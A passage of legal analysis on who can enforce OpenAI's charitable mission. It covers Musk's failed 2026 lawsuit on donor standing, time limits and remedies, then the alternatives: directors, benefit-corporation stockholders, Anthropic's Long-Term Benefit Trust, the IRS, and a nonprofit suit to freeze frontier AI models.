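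But that was the court's fallback reasoning. Vogel's main holding was that the agreement created a contract, not a charitable trust. UCLA would forfeit the money if it broke the contract's conditions, and the donor could sue as a party to it. Musk had no signed agreement, no clause sending the money elsewhere and, by January 2026, no contract claim.

OpenAI also cited decisions that went the other way. In *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), another California appeals court said it was well established that a settlor without a reversionary interest cannot enforce a charitable trust. Federal judges in Los Angeles held in 2016 and 2025 that *L.B. Research* had not changed this. Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss these cases in her order. But OpenAI overstated its point when it said the UCLA agreement gave the donor a right of reversion. As Gonzalez Rogers noted, the money would have gone to another campus,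 not back to the donor.

Gonzalez Rogers also held that Musk could sue under section 5142 of the Corporations Code because he had a special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". This is probably the weakest part of her reasoning. The statute requires a reversionary, contractual or property interest. A special interest is not one of these, and a quasi-contract is an obligation that courts impose to prevent unfairness when the parties have made no real contract.

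### Gifts through donor-advised funds

Musk's money reached OpenAI through YC.org and his donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Federal tax law allows an immediate deduction for a gift to such a fund because the fund's sponsor then owns and controls the money and does not have to follow the donor's recommendations.

OpenAI argued that this arrangement ended any interest Musk had in the money. In its view, if the gifts created a trust at all, the settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. It said no court had ever let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that eventually received the money.

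Its main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (Beeler, 2021). Philip Pinkert had opened a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable in 2007 and later sued, alleging that excessive fees left him less money to direct to charities. Beeler dismissed the case because Pinkert had given up title to the money and control of it in exchange for a tax deduction, and held that he lacked standing both in federal court and under California law.

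The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on narrower grounds. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, Smith (2022) wrote for the court that Pinkert had kept only a right to give advice, and that Schwab had never refused to listen to it. The court did not decide whether he could have sued under California law.

Gonzalez Rogers saw three differences between Pinkert and Musk:

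- Pinkert sued his own fund over a side issue, while Musk was suing the charity that received the money for breaking the terms of the gift.
- Musk relied on a right to advise that he had kept and used, since the funds had sent his money to OpenAI as he recommended.
- Beeler had distinguished Pinkert's case from *L.B. Research* because Pinkert had attached no restriction to his gift, and Musk said that he had.

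She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce. That is a serious concern, because donor-advised funds are a common way to give, and a charity should not escape a donor's terms just because a fund handled the payment.

The second difference matters little, though. Schwab had followed Pinkert's advice too, and OpenAI was not accused of interfering with Musk's right to advise. The third assumes that Musk's terms still applied after his money passed through the funds. His agreements with the funds described his gifts as "unconditional and irrevocable". If he could not bind Fidelity, it is unclear how his terms came to bind OpenAI when Fidelity paid it. Musk's best answer is that he arranged the terms with OpenAI himself and the funds merely delivered the money, but this is hard to reconcile with the tax rule that the funds had full control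 of the money. Gonzalez Rogers did not explain how the terms passed through the funds to OpenAI.

### How far the ruling reaches

The January 2026 order allowed Musk to try to prove that a trust existed, but did not find that one did. The trial did not settle the point either. The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, as Murray and Andhov (2026) explained in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost, but the core question of the case remains unanswered*.

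The order is also one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and neither California's courts nor other federal judges have to follow it. In Delaware, under *Wier*, a donor who has given up all interest in a gift still cannot sue. The order is most useful as an argument for the next donor, who can cite it along with *L.B. Research* and the Third Restatement.

That donor would need terms, in practice written ones. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that such disputes usually involve a written gift agreement. The group, which campaigns for donors' rights, has drafted a model bill for the states because donors often lack standing even with such an agreement. Someone who gave OpenAI money because its mission sounded good would be in much the same position as the rest of the public. If courts followed Gonzalez Rogers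 in accepting terms that merely repeat the mission, however, many more donors could sue, and charities would face more of the litigation that the old rule was meant to prevent.

A donor's suit also protects less than the charity's full purpose. A trust over Musk's gifts would cover his $38 million and whatever a court could trace to it, but it would not automatically cover everything the Foundation owns. His gifts were less than 30 percent of the donations that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020, and a tiny fraction of what investors have put in since.

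A donor's terms may conflict with the interests of humanity. If Musk had proved his open-source term, he could have asked a judge to make OpenAI publish a model that its board had good reason to keep secret, such as one that could help people make biological weapons. Unlike an attorney general, who would have to consider everyone the charity exists to benefit, a donor may insist on the terms of the gift.

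Few people are likely to make such an agreement with OpenAI now, because the Foundation hardly needs gifts. But suppose someone gave it $10 million for published research on AI safety, under a signed agreement that required yearly accounts and sent the money to a university if the Foundation broke the terms. Under *L.B. Research*, that donor would have a good chance of being allowed to sue in California, whatever the state's courts decide about settlors. Winning would put the $10 million back into safety research, at the Foundation or the university, but would give the donor no say over which models OpenAI Group releases.

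## Musk's lawsuit: the trial, the time limit and the remedies

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. The jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. It did not decide whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one.

### The claims that went to trial

The January ruling left four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. On 24 April, the last working day before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two, fraud and constructive fraud, as The Standard's *US judge dismisses Musk's fraud claims in OpenAI case at his request* reported. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, plus one claim against Microsoft for aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

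Musk told the court that he was dropping his fraud claims to streamline the case and focus on holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. He also had less to gain from those claims by then. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), he had stopped asking for compensatory damages, and the judge had ruled that he could not win punitive damages without them. But dropping the claims made Brockman's private notes, some of Musk's most striking evidence, less useful.

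At trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers told jurors that the lawsuit was an attempt to hurt a competitor.

The jurors heard little about whether OpenAI's technology is safe. Law360 reported that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

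### What the advisory jury decided

American courts inherited from England a division between claims decided by a jury and claims decided by a judge. Judges traditionally decide claims for breach of trust. A judge can still ask a jury, called an advisory jury, for its opinion on such a claim, but its verdict does not bind the judge.

Judges rarely use advisory juries. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that a jury can make the outcome of a trial look more legitimate, but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

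The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, 18 May, and had a unanimous verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the questions about the time limit first. The jurors answered only two of its eight questions (MLex, *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court*, 2026) because their answers on timing decided the case.

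They therefore never reached the claim against Microsoft. They also did not consider OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", a rule that can deny relief to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based this defense on Musk's attempts to hire its employees for a rival AI business.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed all three claims that morning. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and promised a brief written ruling.

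Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive". In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Savitt said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

Savitt reads more into the verdict than the jury decided. The jurors must have rejected Musk's account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing, which is more than a technicality. But they did not have to decide why he waited to sue, and the verdict does not clear OpenAI of the conduct he alleged.

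### The two deadlines

Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so that claim was late if the period began before 5 August 2021. He had two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off for that claim was 5 August 2022. Counting the three years back from his earlier state lawsuit, filed in February 2024, would not have helped him, because the cut-off would have been February 2021, after all the events on which OpenAI mainly relied.

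A limitation period normally starts when the last element of a claim is in place. Under California's discovery rule, it starts later if the plaintiff had no reason to know of the claim at that point. The period can start before the plaintiff has proof or is certain. In a fraud case, for example, it starts once the plaintiff is on notice that a statement was false.

Musk needed the discovery rule for claims about anything OpenAI did in 2019, including the transfer of its staff and technology to the for-profit. The table lists the main events, most of them taken from the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

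| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that the other founders are tricking him |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit, OpenAI LP; Musk does not respond |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft announcement of the "capped-profit" company |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces it; Musk asks Altman to say that he has no financial interest in it |
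| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| 14 September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of charitable trust** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit |

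OpenAI argued that Musk had the essential facts by 2019. He knew that a for-profit existed and had investors, and that Altman was telling the public about it. OpenAI also pointed out that it had spent his donations years before the cut-off.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him about the important changes. Altman wrote to him in March 2019 that investors understood "they should never expect a profit", but the cap on their returns was more than $250 billion. In the January order, Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer of substantially all the nonprofit's assets.

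Musk testified to three phases of growing awareness, the last of which began around 2022, according to The Ringer (2026). He said Microsoft's $10 billion deal showed him what had happened. His lawyers also argued that the breach was not complete until that deal, which they said removed the profit caps. If that was right, he would not have needed the discovery rule, because the time limit could not have started running before 2023.

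Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide this question before trial because a jury could have believed either side's account. The verdict form did not require the jurors to name the date on which Musk should have known, only to find that it fell before the cut-offs.

Musk's own terms, open source and nonprofit status, weakened his position. In September 2020, reacting to news that Microsoft had exclusively licensed the language model GPT-3, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open". That remark makes it difficult to conclude that he had no reason to suspect a breach of the open-source condition.

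Musk had a better case on nonprofit status. The nonprofit still controlled the company in 2019, and a donor who believed that investors would never see a profit might have thought the arrangement harmless. But he had been suspicious since 2017, had received the term sheet, and had advisers who could have asked OpenAI where its staff and patents were now. The jury's conclusion was reasonable on this evidence, though not the only reasonable one.

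### From a payment to Musk to a payment to the charity

Musk's lawyers had changed the remedy they wanted less than three weeks before the trial. In a notice of 16 January, they had asked only for "disgorgement", which means handing over wrongful gains. OpenAI's gains would have gone from the OpenAI nonprofit to Musk.

In an amended notice filed on 7 April, Musk asked that all ill-gotten gains, including Microsoft's, go to the charity. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported that he later promised not to "seek an award for himself, xAI, or any fund that he controls". The judge had been concerned that he would use the trial to enrich himself.

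The change made the case look much more like an attempt to protect a charity. The first version would have taken more than $100 billion out of a charity and given it to a donor, which was an odd way to enforce a duty to all of humanity. But Musk was still asking for a sum based on a calculation designed for that version.

His damages expert, Paul Wazzan, had multiplied the current value of the for-profit by the nonprofit's share of it and by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. If the business is worth $500 billion and the charity owns 26 percent, the charity's stake is worth $130 billion. Crediting Musk with half of that gives $65 billion. Crediting him only with his share of early cash donations, a little under 30 percent, gives about $37 billion. The result depends heavily on how much credit Musk deserves for his advice and reputation as well as his money.

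Wazzan's highest figure for OpenAI's gains was $109.43 billion. The total at trial was $134 billion, presumably because it included Microsoft's gains, which his report also covered. Several news organizations reported the amount at stake as $150 billion. Even $134 billion is about 3,500 times what Musk donated.

In a filing of 10 April, OpenAI (2026) opposed the new request, arguing that Wazzan had measured the wrong party's gains. When asked at his deposition what portion of OpenAI's wrongful gains belonged to the nonprofit, Wazzan answered, "All of it." He did not calculate what Altman, Brockman or any other OpenAI entity had gained. If the nonprofit made all the gains, ordering it to return them to itself would achieve nothing.

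Musk would have needed a new calculation showing who else had profited at the charity's expense. Obvious candidates included Microsoft and Brockman, who testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

OpenAI also argued that recovering money for the nonprofit is a "derivative" claim, meaning a claim that belongs to the organization but is brought by someone else on its behalf. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed Musk's derivative claims in 2025 because he had no right to bring them. Musk could reply that any settlor who enforces a charitable trust asks for the property to go back to the trust. That reply works for his own gifts but is weaker for the charity's other losses.

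### Removing Altman and undoing the restructuring

Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman from their jobs as officers. OpenAI replied that section 5223 of California's Corporations Code lets only a director, enough of the members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director. The attorney general had brought both of the cases that Musk's lawyers cited. Musk was probably asking for something that only a public official or an insider could obtain.

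Musk's lawyers also proposed that the court supervise OpenAI's compliance with its founding commitments. OpenAI said this would have put every future product release, fundraising round and corporate transaction under the judge's authority. Few judges would want to take on this supervision, which courts usually leave to a charity's board.

Musk's lawyers said their most fundamental request was to unwind the October 2025 recapitalization. OpenAI objected that this would displace the two attorneys general who had reviewed the recapitalization.

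A court could have done it in principle, because neither attorney general's decision was a court judgment. If a judge found that the restructuring had misused trust property, the two officials' decisions not to object would be evidence in OpenAI's favor but would not make the breach lawful.

The practical obstacles were much greater. Section 5142 limits the canceling of contracts to protect absent parties and good-faith buyers. Those limits were a serious barrier because many investors had received shares in OpenAI Group, and Microsoft was the only outside investor that was a defendant at trial.

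Musk was also late to object to the deal. He learned of the planned terms in September 2025 but did not ask the judge to stop it, and he did not amend his complaint after the deal closed. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings. In 2024, Musk's lawyers had asked for an injunction "absent" approval from the attorneys general, and by the trial OpenAI could say it had met that condition.

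Unwinding the deal might not have given Musk what he wanted. It would have restored OpenAI's previous structure, a capped-profit company with outside investors, which he also regarded as a breach. To return the lab to the nonprofit, the judge would have had to undo the 2019 transfer of staff and technology, after investors had put in billions of dollars over seven years.

Gonzalez Rogers never had to decide any of this. She was hearing evidence on remedies without the jury, and Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk told her there was a verdict.

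### Whether time limits reward concealment

Musk said the decision would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He worries that a charity's leaders could hide a breach until the deadline passes and then keep what they took.

The discovery rule is meant to prevent this, because the period does not run against a donor who has no reason to suspect anything. It works less well when leaders disclose only part of a change, because a donor may then know enough to start the period but too little to prove a breach. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit remained in full control, that investors' returns were capped and that nothing had gone wrong. His three years to sue had passed by the time the commercial business had plainly outgrown the charity.

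Donors in this position can ask questions while they wait, and Musk was better placed than most to get answers. A donor who gave $500 would rarely see a term sheet, so a court should be slower to find that they had notice. The verdict concerned what Musk, an unusually well-informed donor, knew, and it does not bind courts in other cases.

Time limits also protect charities. A hospital that spent a gift on a new wing cannot easily answer a claim 15 years later that the donor wanted a laboratory. Witnesses forget, staff leave, and other people make commitments assuming the matter is settled.

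A time limit also stops donors from holding back claims like Musk's indefinitely to see whether the charity succeeds. Wazzan based his figure on OpenAI's current value, so the claim became more valuable the longer Musk waited. If OpenAI had failed, Musk would have had nothing to sue for and would have lost nothing by waiting.

California's attorney general can still bring the same complaint on the public's behalf, and has ten years to do so instead of three. The longer limit protects against concealment, but only if the attorney general chooses to sue. Murray and Andhov concluded more broadly that private individuals cannot be relied on to enforce nonprofits' duties.

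### The appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of a filed notice of appeal, a brief or a ruling. (Musk's company xAI did file a brief there in August, but in a separate case that accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.)

One possible explanation is that the rest of the lawsuit was unfinished. A party can normally appeal only after the trial court has decided every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. Gonzalez Rogers had left the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk for a second phase of the case.

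Musk would have a hard time overturning the finding on timing itself. After the verdict, the judge pointed out that when he should have known of his claims was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts seldom disturb a trial judge's findings of fact if there is reasonable evidence for them.

Musk would do better to look for an error of law. He could argue that the 2023 Microsoft deal was a new breach with its own three-year period, or that notice of one step in a gradual change should not count as notice of the next. He could also challenge the role of the advisory jury, which he accused Gonzalez Rogers of using as a "fig leaf" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The decision was legally hers, so he could argue that she relied on the verdict without explaining her own view of the evidence. If the Ninth Circuit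 agreed, it would probably send the case back for her to explain her findings, and she could reach the same result.

An appeal could also hurt other donors. OpenAI could ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the dismissal on a different ground, that Musk never had the right to sue. If the court agreed, the January ruling in favor of donors would lose most of its value, and federal judges across the western states would have a much more authoritative decision to follow.

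## Other possible enforcers

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claims about directors' duties because he had left OpenAI's board years earlier. A current director of the Foundation could bring those claims without having donated to it. Four other routes to enforcement also avoid the obstacles a donor faces, though most protect something narrower than the Foundation's purpose.

| Route | Who may act | Ground | Remedy | Main obstacle |
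|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's board | A current director | Breach of the charitable purpose | Injunction, repayment to the charity | The board picks its own members |
| Stockholders of OpenAI Group | Holders of 2 percent, or of $2 million in stock after a listing | Failure to balance profit with the mission | Mostly an injunction | Judges defer to directors |
| Tax law | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Insiders' gains at the charity's expense | Taxes on insiders, loss of the exemption | Outsiders cannot make the IRS act |
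| Unfair competition law | Anyone who lost money or property | An unlawful or unfair business practice | Injunction, restitution | Proving the loss |
| Relator action | Anyone the attorney general authorizes | The same as the attorney general's | The same as the attorney general's | Getting permission |

### Directors who disagree with the board

In California, a director who sues under section 5142 could ask a judge to block a deal or to make a colleague repay the charity.

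Delaware law is less favorable to suits by directors. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of a business corporation sue on the corporation's behalf, largely because the stockholders could already do so. That reason is weaker for the Foundation, which has no stockholders. Under the 2016 bylaws, the Foundation's directors are also its members, and members of a Delaware nonstock corporation can generally sue on its behalf, as stockholders can in a business corporation. A Foundation director would therefore have a fair argument for being allowed to sue in either state.

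Directors also have better access to evidence than outsiders. Delaware law lets them inspect their corporation's records for purposes related to their job, so Paul Christiano, as a Foundation director, could read the Foundation's minutes and its contract with OpenAI Group without a subpoena. He has no clear right to inspect OpenAI Group's own files, because he is only an observer on that company's board.

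The main obstacle is that the Foundation's directors choose who joins them. Under *Turner v. Victoria*, a board cannot end a lawsuit by voting out the director who filed it, but it can avoid electing people who seem likely to file one. A director who sues might also have to pay their own lawyers while the charity pays for the other side's.

Some limits on suits by directors are reasonable. Without them, a director who loses a vote could ask a court to reopen it, and directors who expect litigation may stop speaking frankly. But a director may be the only person who both knows of a serious breach and has the right to sue.

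### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Directors with enough votes can act without going to court. On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) fired Altman as chief executive. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and quit the company that day.

The board accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave no examples at the time. In a letter the following year, Public Citizen complained that the board had not known about the release of ChatGPT and other important matters. Toner later said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

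OpenAI's employees had money at stake, since a planned sale of their stock valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft offered to hire them, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to go. Sutskever changed sides and signed it too. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

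During the dispute, Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was right about the charity's purpose, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation does not require the company to survive. But if the company had collapsed, its staff would probably have moved to Microsoft, which has no charitable duty. A director who cared only about the mission could honestly have decided that Altman's return was the lesser harm.

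It is also uncertain whether the board fired Altman to protect the mission. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion and had fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety. Toner and McCauley concluded more broadly in *The Economist* that companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

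No director sued, and a judge could have done little, because a court can rule that a dismissal was valid but cannot order 700 people to keep working for a company. *Turner* protects only directors who have already filed suit, so Toner and McCauley would have had to sue before they agreed to leave.

The episode is weak evidence about how a better-prepared board would fare, because the directors had no permanent successor ready and never gave employees a full explanation. A board that could show the staff a specific danger might persuade many of them to stay. Still, this is the only time OpenAI's directors are known to have used their most important power against its management, and they lost within a week even though they had the legal right to use it.

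### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so it has stockholders who can sue its directors. Under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public benefit, which is the Foundation's mission.

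Under section 365(b), beneficiaries have no claim, because a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does. Charity law also stops most beneficiaries from suing, but the attorney general represents them. The law on public benefit corporations doesn't appoint anyone to represent them.

Only stockholders with a large enough stake can enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of stock. An earlier version, reproduced as the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided that stockholders who met the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", so smaller holders could argue that they could still bring other kinds of suit. The current text also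 applies the threshold to "any other type of action".

A stock market listing would greatly reduce the stake needed to sue. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2 percent is about $17 billion, which only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other big investors could own. After a listing, $2 million in stock would be enough, or roughly 0.0002 percent of the company. A wealthy safety nonprofit could afford that, so a listing may let outsiders buy a right to sue over OpenAI's mission, which charity law has never offered.

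Delaware normally requires a plaintiff suing on the company's behalf to have owned stock when the directors made the decision being challenged. A nonprofit therefore could not read about a reckless release in the news, buy $2 million in stock and then sue over it.

A stockholder would find it much harder to win a suit than to bring one. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose OpenAI Group's directors cut the budget for testing models' effects on mental health by 90 percent to meet a profit target. If they had read and discussed a staff report on the risks, a stockholder would have to show that the cut was close to irrational.

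Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over balancing. Under section 365(c), a disinterested director who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a stockholder who wins would usually get an order changing the decision but no money from the directors.

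Decisions on safety and security could be easier to challenge because OpenAI Group's certificate requires the directors to consider only the mission on those issues. A stockholder could argue that a suit to enforce this rule is not a suit over balancing, so the section 367 threshold does not apply. An investor could challenge the rule itself because it requires directors to ignore two of the three interests that section 365(a) requires them to weigh. OpenAI could answer that Delaware gives companies wide freedom to limit their directors' choices in the certificate. No court seems to have ruled on either argument.

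The Foundation held 26 percent of the equity at closing, easily enough to meet the threshold. But it has little reason to sue directors it can replace, and nine of its own 11 directors would be among the defendants. If those directors refused to act on an obvious breach, an attorney general or a dissenting Foundation director could argue that the refusal violated the charity's purpose.

Most other stockholders want a good return, and they can use the same balancing duty to complain that the directors gave profit too *little* weight. The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors who choose the public benefit. In ABC News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, whose directors felt bound to accept Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. That protection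 helps directors who already want to put humanity first, but it doesn't motivate others to do so.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this legal form gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh the public benefit. But the form puts no pressure on the board to do so, and the trust is meant to supply that pressure.

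The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold Class T stock, which elects four of the company's seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so they can replace most of the board without going to court. According to Anthropic, the stock has no economic rights. In that respect, the trustees are better placed than the Foundation's directors, most of whom help run the company they oversee.

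The trustees' control of the board has limits. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *TechCrunch* report, Anthropic's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trustees' choice for one designated seat and put the matter to an employee vote. The trustees would then be sure of only three of the seven seats. After the listing, the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

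If the trustees neglected their purpose, very few people could take them to court. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped design the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They did not publish the required percentage or holding period.

Neither the company nor its long-term stockholders are well suited to protecting humanity. The company would sue through its board, and the trustees elect most of the board. Long-term stockholders are independent of the trustees but benefit from higher profits, so they are more likely to object to too much caution than to too little.

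An attorney general probably cannot enforce the duties of Anthropic's trustees. Delaware law allows a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of particular beneficiaries, and lets the trust's founding document name who may enforce it. If a purpose trust is also charitable, an attorney general could enforce it. But Anthropic's trustees must see that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, and a charity cannot have private profit as one of its purposes.

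Stockholders may also be able to change the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that a supermajority could amend it without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" for investors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this left no public proof that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. That goes too far as a prediction, because the required supermajority was due to grow over time, and the founders' new voting power may make that supermajority impossible to reach without them. But its criticism of the secrecy was fair. In October 2026, loops reported that the trust agreement was still not public.

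Anthropic has planned for the trust's stock to pass to other holders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, said directors would still have to follow the company's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But under section 367, only stockholders could enforce the directors' balancing duty. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, a plaintiff would need about $30 billion in stock to sue before a listing, and $2 million afterwards.

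### The Internal Revenue Service

The tax rules for charities apply to the Foundation but not to Anthropic's trust, because only the Foundation is a charity with a 501(c)(3) exemption. Those rules prohibit private inurement, meaning that none of the charity's net earnings may go to insiders, although it may pay them a fair salary. The charity also may not give outsiders more than an incidental private benefit.

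Before 1996, the IRS could do little about a charity's violation except overlook it or revoke its tax exemption. That year Congress added a penalty for excess benefit transactions, in which a charity gives an insider more than it gets back. The insider must return the excess and pay a 25 percent tax on it.

Suppose a director owns a company that sells the Foundation $60 million worth of computing for $100 million. The excess benefit is $40 million. The director owes a tax of $10 million and must also return the $40 million with interest. If the director doesn't return it in time, the IRS can impose a further tax of 200 percent, or $80 million. Other directors who knowingly approved the deal owe 10 percent, but the law caps their combined tax at $20,000.

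Critics of OpenAI have often raised this kind of claim. Public Citizen warned in a 2024 letter that partnerships with companies in which Altman held shares could amount to "improper inurement". The *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's stakes at more than $2 billion across about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also lists Sierra, an OpenAI partner whose chief executive, Bret Taylor, chairs OpenAI's board.

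The claim faces three difficulties. OpenAI Group, not the Foundation, appears to do most of this business. Treasury regulations count benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls, but for a stock corporation, control means owning more than half the stock by vote or value. The Foundation has about a quarter of the value, so it would meet this test only if its Class N stock, which appoints the directors, counts as most of the vote. That is plausible but not certain.

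The payment must also reach an insider. If OpenAI Group overpaid Cerebras, the money would go to the chipmaker, which the law treats as an insider only if insiders and their families hold more than 35 percent of its voting power. Otherwise, the IRS would have to show that Cerebras was a channel for paying insiders. Finally, the price must have been too high, and the IRS has to prove this if board members without a conflict approved the deal, used data on comparable prices, and recorded their reasons.

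California's rules on self-dealing raise a similar question. A letter quoted by ArcaMax in May 2026 invoked the approval procedure in section 5233 of the Corporations Code. Under that procedure, directors without a stake in a deal must approve it after finding that the charity could not reasonably have got better terms. But the section covers a charity's own transactions, and OpenAI could argue that OpenAI Group's contracts are not the Foundation's.

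The IRS could also challenge the Foundation's status as a public charity. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed the annual return used by public charities, which normally need broad public support. A charity that relies mainly on investment income may instead be a private foundation. A private foundation and its insiders together generally may not hold more than 20 percent of a business's voting stock, and the tax on the excess starts at 10 percent of its value. If this rule applied, it could force the Foundation to sell part of its stake in OpenAI Group and perhaps lose the control it could use to protect its charitable purpose.

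Outsiders can send the IRS a complaint, but they can't make it act or learn what it did, because tax information is confidential. Two Supreme Court decisions also prevent them from suing over how the IRS treats another organization. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients challenged the IRS's decision to let hospitals keep their exemption while offering less free care. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), parents of Black children argued that the IRS was failing to deny exemptions to segregated private schools. The Court held that neither group had standing, partly because it was uncertain whether a different tax policy would change what the hospitals or schools did.

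A whistleblower can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the IRS collects in a large case. This gives employees with access to contracts a good reason to report them, but employees still cannot force the IRS to investigate.

The IRS is useful because its penalty falls on the insider who profited, its agents know how to value a contract, and it has no home-state employer to protect. But it answers to the federal government, whose attitude toward a charity may be political. In 2025 President Trump said publicly that Harvard should lose its tax exemption. And an OpenAI board that sincerely took too many risks would have broken none of these rules if nobody gained improperly.

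The report card notes that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation into Altman's dealings and that ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine them before OpenAI's listing. The commission could require OpenAI to disclose the dealings to investors, but it has no authority to decide whether the dealings served humanity.

### The Public Citizen suit

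On 12 November 2026 the nonprofits Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The defendants include the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

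The groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which California's attorney general also used in his own suit four days later. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) counted five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing AGI at all.

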